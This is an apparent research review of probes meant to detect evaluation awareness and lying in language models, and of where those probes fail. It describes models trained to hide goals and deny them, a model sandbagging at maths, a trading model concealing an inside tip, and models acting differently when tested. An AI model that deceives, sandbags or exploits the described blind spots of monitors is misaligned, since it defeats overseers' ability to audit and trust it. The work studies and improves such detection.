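The standard probe had learned to recognise the format. It labelled almost every rewritten request as a test, but it labelled none of the conversational tests that way. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages in an academic tone but kept their free form, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests, so it was responding to the layout rather than formal language.

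A rewriting error nearly hid the size of this effect. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes included the answer to the question it had written, and the standard probe labelled only 55–70% of those early rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. Benchmark questions don't normally come with answers, so including them probably made the rewrites look less like tests.

### Did the new probe learn context?

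Training on all four groups cut the false positives from 94.5% to 7.2%. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) interprets this as recovering a genuine signal of context. But the design doesn't separate context from the source of the prompts, only from their format. Both groups of real requests come from ShareGPT and the tests don't, so a probe that recognised the topics ShareGPT users write about could get the same scores. Devbunova tested the new probe on a held-out fifth of the same collections, which can't show whether it detects context or those topics.

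The conversational prompts are also doubtful as tests. MuTual normally asks which reply best continues a dialogue, but Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, which leaves nothing to answer. She describes this as an approximation. Since a single line of conversation gives no sign that it comes from a test, the standard probe's 0% may accurately reflect what the model recognised. The new probe's 100% suggests that it learned to recognise MuTual, whose lines were also shorter than the other prompts.

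Devbunova tested both probes on 920 prompts from two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Neither probe labelled any of the prompts as a test. The new probe failed to generalise to these tests, unless the model itself represented them as real requests, which is possible because real people send harmful requests too.

A stronger check would test on whole sources left out of the training data, such as a different collection of user conversations and informal tests that still give the model a task. Joint estimation can't separate source from context in the existing data because the two never vary independently.

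### Pairs that mention an evaluator

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) instead uses 16 matched pairs of prompts from earlier research. The prompts in each pair set the same task and differ only in wording that suggests real use or a test, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The probe's direction is the average difference in activations across the pairs.

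They then checked whether this direction separates real user messages from prompts in MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. In all six models, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5), and random directions did worse. This is less impressive than 98.8%, but the test is harder because neither collection was used to find the direction.

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two test collections differ in topic, style and length, but argue that a direction from matched pairs is unlikely to track such features. Such a direction can still respond to something else in new prompts. For instance, "AI evaluator" might suggest a technical or official setting, and MASK prompts may do so too. At several layers, especially in the two Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rank real messages as more test-like than the tests. Picking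 the best of many layers after seeing the results also makes the probe look better than it is.

The probe's scores were only weakly related to what the models wrote. A judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK. The correlation between the judge's scores and the probe's was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, but the responses don't provide independent support for the probe.

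Heidari and colleagues also added the direction to the models' activations as the models generated text. In three of the four models, pushing towards "evaluation" raised the judge's score by up to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The direction can therefore affect whether a model mentions being tested. But it came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so it may simply make the topic more likely to come up.

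### Is format a confounder or a clue?

If an evaluator and a user send a model exactly the same text, the model's activations are the same, and no probe can tell the two apart. A model can recognise a test only from clues in the text, and format is one of them, so we should not expect a probe to detect evaluation regardless of how the prompt looks. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness, is designed to include questions that rely on structural and pragmatic cues.

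Suppose nine in ten multiple-choice questions a model receives come from tests. The model would be right to classify the next one as a probable test, even if it turned out to be a student's homework. The probe's 94.5% "false positives" may therefore be accurate readings of the model's incorrect classification. They are false only if the probe is meant to detect where the prompt came from.

Whether format is a confounder depends on which relationship we are testing. Evaluators choose formats that are easy to grade, so format lies on the causal path from being tested to the model's belief that it is being tested. (In a multiple-choice exam, format is arguably part of the test itself.) But format also affects the activations directly, because the model has to represent the layout to read the question. Format is therefore a common cause of the model's belief and the probe's output, so the probe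 could track the layout without tracking the belief.

| Question | What changes in a valid pair | What stays fixed | Correct output for a real request in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the probe sort tests from real use? | The prompt's origin and everything that usually goes with it | Nothing in particular | Real use |
| Does the probe track the model's belief that it is being tested? | The belief, through any convincing clue | The format | Whatever the model believes |
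| Does the model use clues other than format? | One other clue, such as who is asking | Format, topic and length | Less test-like than a benchmark question in the same format |

Testing whether a probe tracks belief also requires pairs in which the format changes but the belief doesn't. A researcher could give both versions the same convincing explanation, for example that a student wants help with homework. If the probe's output still changed with the format, the probe would be a format detector. The researcher would need separate evidence that the explanation had convinced the model.

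### The components of deception

Deception is harder to test because it has several components. A typical lie is a false statement by someone who believes it is false and intends to mislead, which here means wanting the listener to accept the statement despite thinking it false. The table shows which combinations of these components researchers can build.

| Statement | Believes it is false | Intends to mislead | Example | Can researchers build it? |
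|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Yes | Yes | An ordinary lie | Yes, but the intent is hard to verify |
| False | Yes | No | An actor's line | Yes, by asking for fiction |
| False | No | No | An honest mistake | Yes, with a question the model gets wrong |
| True | Yes | Yes | A lie that happens to be true | Yes, by giving the model a false record to contradict |
| True | Yes | No | An actor's line that happens to be true | Yes, with a false record and a request for fiction |
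| True | No | No | An honest statement | Yes |
| Either | No | Yes | None | No |

The last row is impossible by definition, because nobody can intend to mislead someone into accepting a claim while thinking the claim is true. A speaker can mislead with a true statement, as in a half-truth, but then the speaker wants the listener to accept some other claim, which the speaker thinks is false. So intent can't vary independently of belief.

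A statement's truth can vary independently of what the model believes, but a probe of the model's activations can't detect the difference. Suppose a model reads in a record that a shop is closed and tells a customer that it is open. If the record is wrong, the statement is true, yet the model's activations are the same as if the record were right. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) therefore try to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes are false, regardless of whether they are false or what the model intends.

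Other definitions would label the same answer differently. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant. Under this definition, a model told to play a flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite at the time, and they warn that role-play may lead the model to sincerely adopt the false belief.

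### Changing one component at a time

Hollinsworth and colleagues varied belief while keeping the words the same by comparing two versions of a model that researchers had trained to pursue different hidden goals and deny having them. When both versions deny the same goal, the denial can be a lie from one and honest from the other. Their probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The two versions' training also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't perfectly isolate belief either.

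They also tried to change belief within one model. They kept only multiple-choice questions that the model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to another answer. Resampling the same prompt gave them both the original answer and the hinted one, so a probe couldn't succeed by reading the prompt alone. But the hint was presented as coming from an answer key, so a model that switches may actually believe the hinted answer.

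*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tests for intent by varying what the listener already knows. In its scenario, a trading system receives a secret tip about a merger, trades on it, and must tell its manager whether it had inside information. If the manager already knows about the tip, a false answer can't mislead her. The preference for concealing the tip was stronger when she didn't know than when she did, by 33 percentage points in one model and 13 in another. With negatively worded questions, the differences were only 8 points and 1 point.

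The version of the prompt in which Amy knows also repeats that the news reached Alpha before it was public, which is the correct answer to her question. Part of the effect could come from this reminder rather than from Amy's knowledge. Telling the model that a different manager knows would keep the reminder while leaving Amy uninformed.

Shkolnikov also shows why a false answer isn't enough to show that a model prefers to deceive. Language models usually generate words partly at random, and his models sometimes gave a false answer while assigning a higher probability to the true one. Even when a model prefers to mislead, its aim may come from the prompt or from patterns in its training data. None of his experiments could show that the aim was the model's own.

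Confidence can also vary separately from belief. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) changed the instructions for giving a false answer while still requiring the answer to be false. This made the answers more committed in all nine comparisons, but moved the measure of the model's belief in them by at most 0.035. A detector built from pairs that contrast confident lies with hesitant honest answers could therefore detect confidence instead of deception.

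### What the usual training pairs change

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes instruction pairs as the standard training data for deception probes. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built theirs from 306 true facts. In each pair, one prompt describes the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive, and both are followed by the same unfinished sentence from the assistant, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The researchers use only the activations for the assistant's words, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "honest" or "deceptive" in the prompt.

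The assistant hasn't said anything false in either prompt, but the two prompts give it different instructions. Changing the instruction may create an intent to deceive, but it also changes the assistant's persona and what it would mean to obey.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that these pairs do capture intent. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. These results don't show which aspect of the prompts the probes use.

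*Rift* (2026) has the model invent its own lie in a bluffing game, rather than telling it what to say, and compares the lie with the model's answer about the same fact when helping a teammate. Every lie scored higher on the paper's measure than the matching honest answer. But the two also differ in whether the model is competing or cooperating, and in the answer itself.

### How the scores change on new kinds of deception

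Bajwa and Poesio's best probes separated honest from deceptive prompts perfectly on facts held out from training. The best probe scored 0.992 on AI Liar, a set of 54 examples, but none scored above 0.706 on Roleplaying, a set of 742. The researchers suggest that the structure of the data explains the gap. In AI Liar, as in the training pairs, the assistant's words are identical and only the background makes them honest or deceptive, whereas in Roleplaying the background is identical and the answers differ. Model size may also matter, since an earlier probe on a much larger model scored 0.964 on Roleplaying.

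Natarajan and colleagues tested a standard instruction-pair probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. Its scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with the highest in a game where the model had to convince someone of a falsehood. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson was told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing knew about a software fault before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have been responding to the model's failure to do what its role required.

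Von Klinski and colleagues tested this explanation. In one test, a user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so only the false answer follows the formatting instruction. They also collected answers from models playing 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. At first, each false answer came after the character's prompt and each true answer came after the ordinary assistant's prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated which answer was true.

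The table gives the AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Contrast in the probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions, same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive replies in role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
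| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All the probes looked good when the prompts differed. Two of them fell below chance when the prompts were the same, and only the last, which von Klinski and colleagues designed themselves, passed the obedience test. That probe's training data include questions accompanied by an order to give the wrong answer, so truth and obedience no longer go together.

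The researchers say that probe's perfect score on the obedience test isn't surprising, because they built its training data to break this link. Its 0.976 on the characters' answers is better evidence. But removing known confounders doesn't guarantee that none are left. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and the researchers' two other confounder tests almost perfectly, but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

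A high score here is also undesirable for some purposes. When a user asks the model to play a flat-earther, its answers contradict what it normally says, but they don't mislead the user. If the goal is to detect an intent to mislead, a probe that flags those answers is giving false positives.

### Lies that come from training

Prompted lies may differ from lies that a model has learned to tell. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and for most families found little evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to deny a secret may have learned to produce the denial without believing the secret.

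They therefore trained 13 new models and looked for evidence of the hidden belief in other situations. One model believes that its user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. In new situations like this one, the models acted on their trained belief 60% or 78% of the time on average, depending on the underlying model.

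The detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where guessing gives 0.5) fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for an instruction-pair probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a "Did you lie?" probe. The median AUROC was still 0.75 for both, which suggests that the threshold for calling something a lie was part of the problem.

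A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. Some circularity like this is hard to avoid, because researchers need evidence of what a model believes to show that it is lying. They can therefore test detectors only on lies they already have some way to detect.

### Can a probe work despite impure pairs?

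There is a good case that a deception probe can work in new situations, but its training data needs to contain a signal that carries over to them, and the probe needs to use that signal instead of the others. Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* with a probe trained on role-play, which scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three new sets of deceptive answers.

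They then broke the training activations down into 100 components, ordered by how much variation each explains, and searched for a small subset that worked on the new data. With 15 and 14 components on average, the scores on the two harder sets rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The probe still learned its weights only from role-play, so the impure pairs already contained a transferable signal. But finding it required labelled examples from the new sets. When a language model chose the components without those examples, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

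Variety in the training data can also help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on other kinds of falsehood failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. This is weaker evidence than success on a kind of lie left out of training.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide that stronger kind of evidence. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of them artificial. In many, a user asks the model whether its last answer was accurate. Both that answer and the model's reply may be honest or deceptive, so "yes" is sometimes true and sometimes a lie, and a probe can't detect the lie from the word alone. Almost all these lies contradict something in the transcript or a well-known fact, so a reader could spot them without knowing anything about the model.

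The researchers then tested the probes on models' denials of their hidden goals, which no reader could identify as lies. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues' study. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two more. These results make it hard to argue that a probe needs pure pairs. But the model's probability of admitting the lie when asked whether it had been truthful worked just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

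The probe scored only 0.63 on the remaining model, which was trained to underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has this goal when asked about it, so its denial may be honest. They support this with a second method of reading activations, and the probe's score rose to 0.93 after they showed the model an example of its own behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but researchers need such independent evidence each time they explain a miss this way, because the probe could never fail if they relabelled every lie it missed as honest.

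### False alarms and missed cases

False alarms matter most when lies are rare. Cooney and colleagues found a calibration error in the code behind a well-known deception probe from 2025. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe catches 73.2% of lies, not the 96% or more that its developers had reported. If 100 of a model's 100,000 answers were lies, a probe with these rates would catch about 73 of them and raise 999 false alarms. About 93% of its alarms would be false, so reviewers might start to ignore it.

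Some users would also see more false alarms than others. Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe flagged many harmless examples of fiction, so novelists would see more false alarms than accountants. A developer who used such a probe to decide which answers to discourage could end up discouraging honest answers in cases like the Boeing one.

The main danger of a missed lie is that it falsely reassures the auditor. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal, and the probe doesn't flag the denial. If the probe catches 94% of such lies and has a false-alarm rate of 3%, the chance of a lie falls to about 0.7%. If it catches only 2% and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the chance stays at 10%.

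Both pairs of figures come from Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments with hidden goals. The lower pair comes from a model trained to steer business customers, but not free users, towards a fictional cloud provider. When free users asked about this goal, the model denied it, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" it has no such goal when serving free users. If so, the probe was not wrong about the model's belief, but an auditor who tested only the free version would still have missed the goal.

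How much these errors matter depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe can be useful for the weak hope even if it detects something that only accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope requires evidence that the probe detects the belief itself, which Cooney and colleagues consider well out of reach for the detectors they tested.

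A false alarm about evaluation awareness may lead a developer to throw out a valid result, or to conclude that a model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. A missed case may lead the developer to trust good behaviour that wouldn't continue in real use. Devbunova's standard probe could cause both errors. It would flag a student's multiple-choice homework and miss a realistic test written as a casual message, even if the model had recognised the test from its content.
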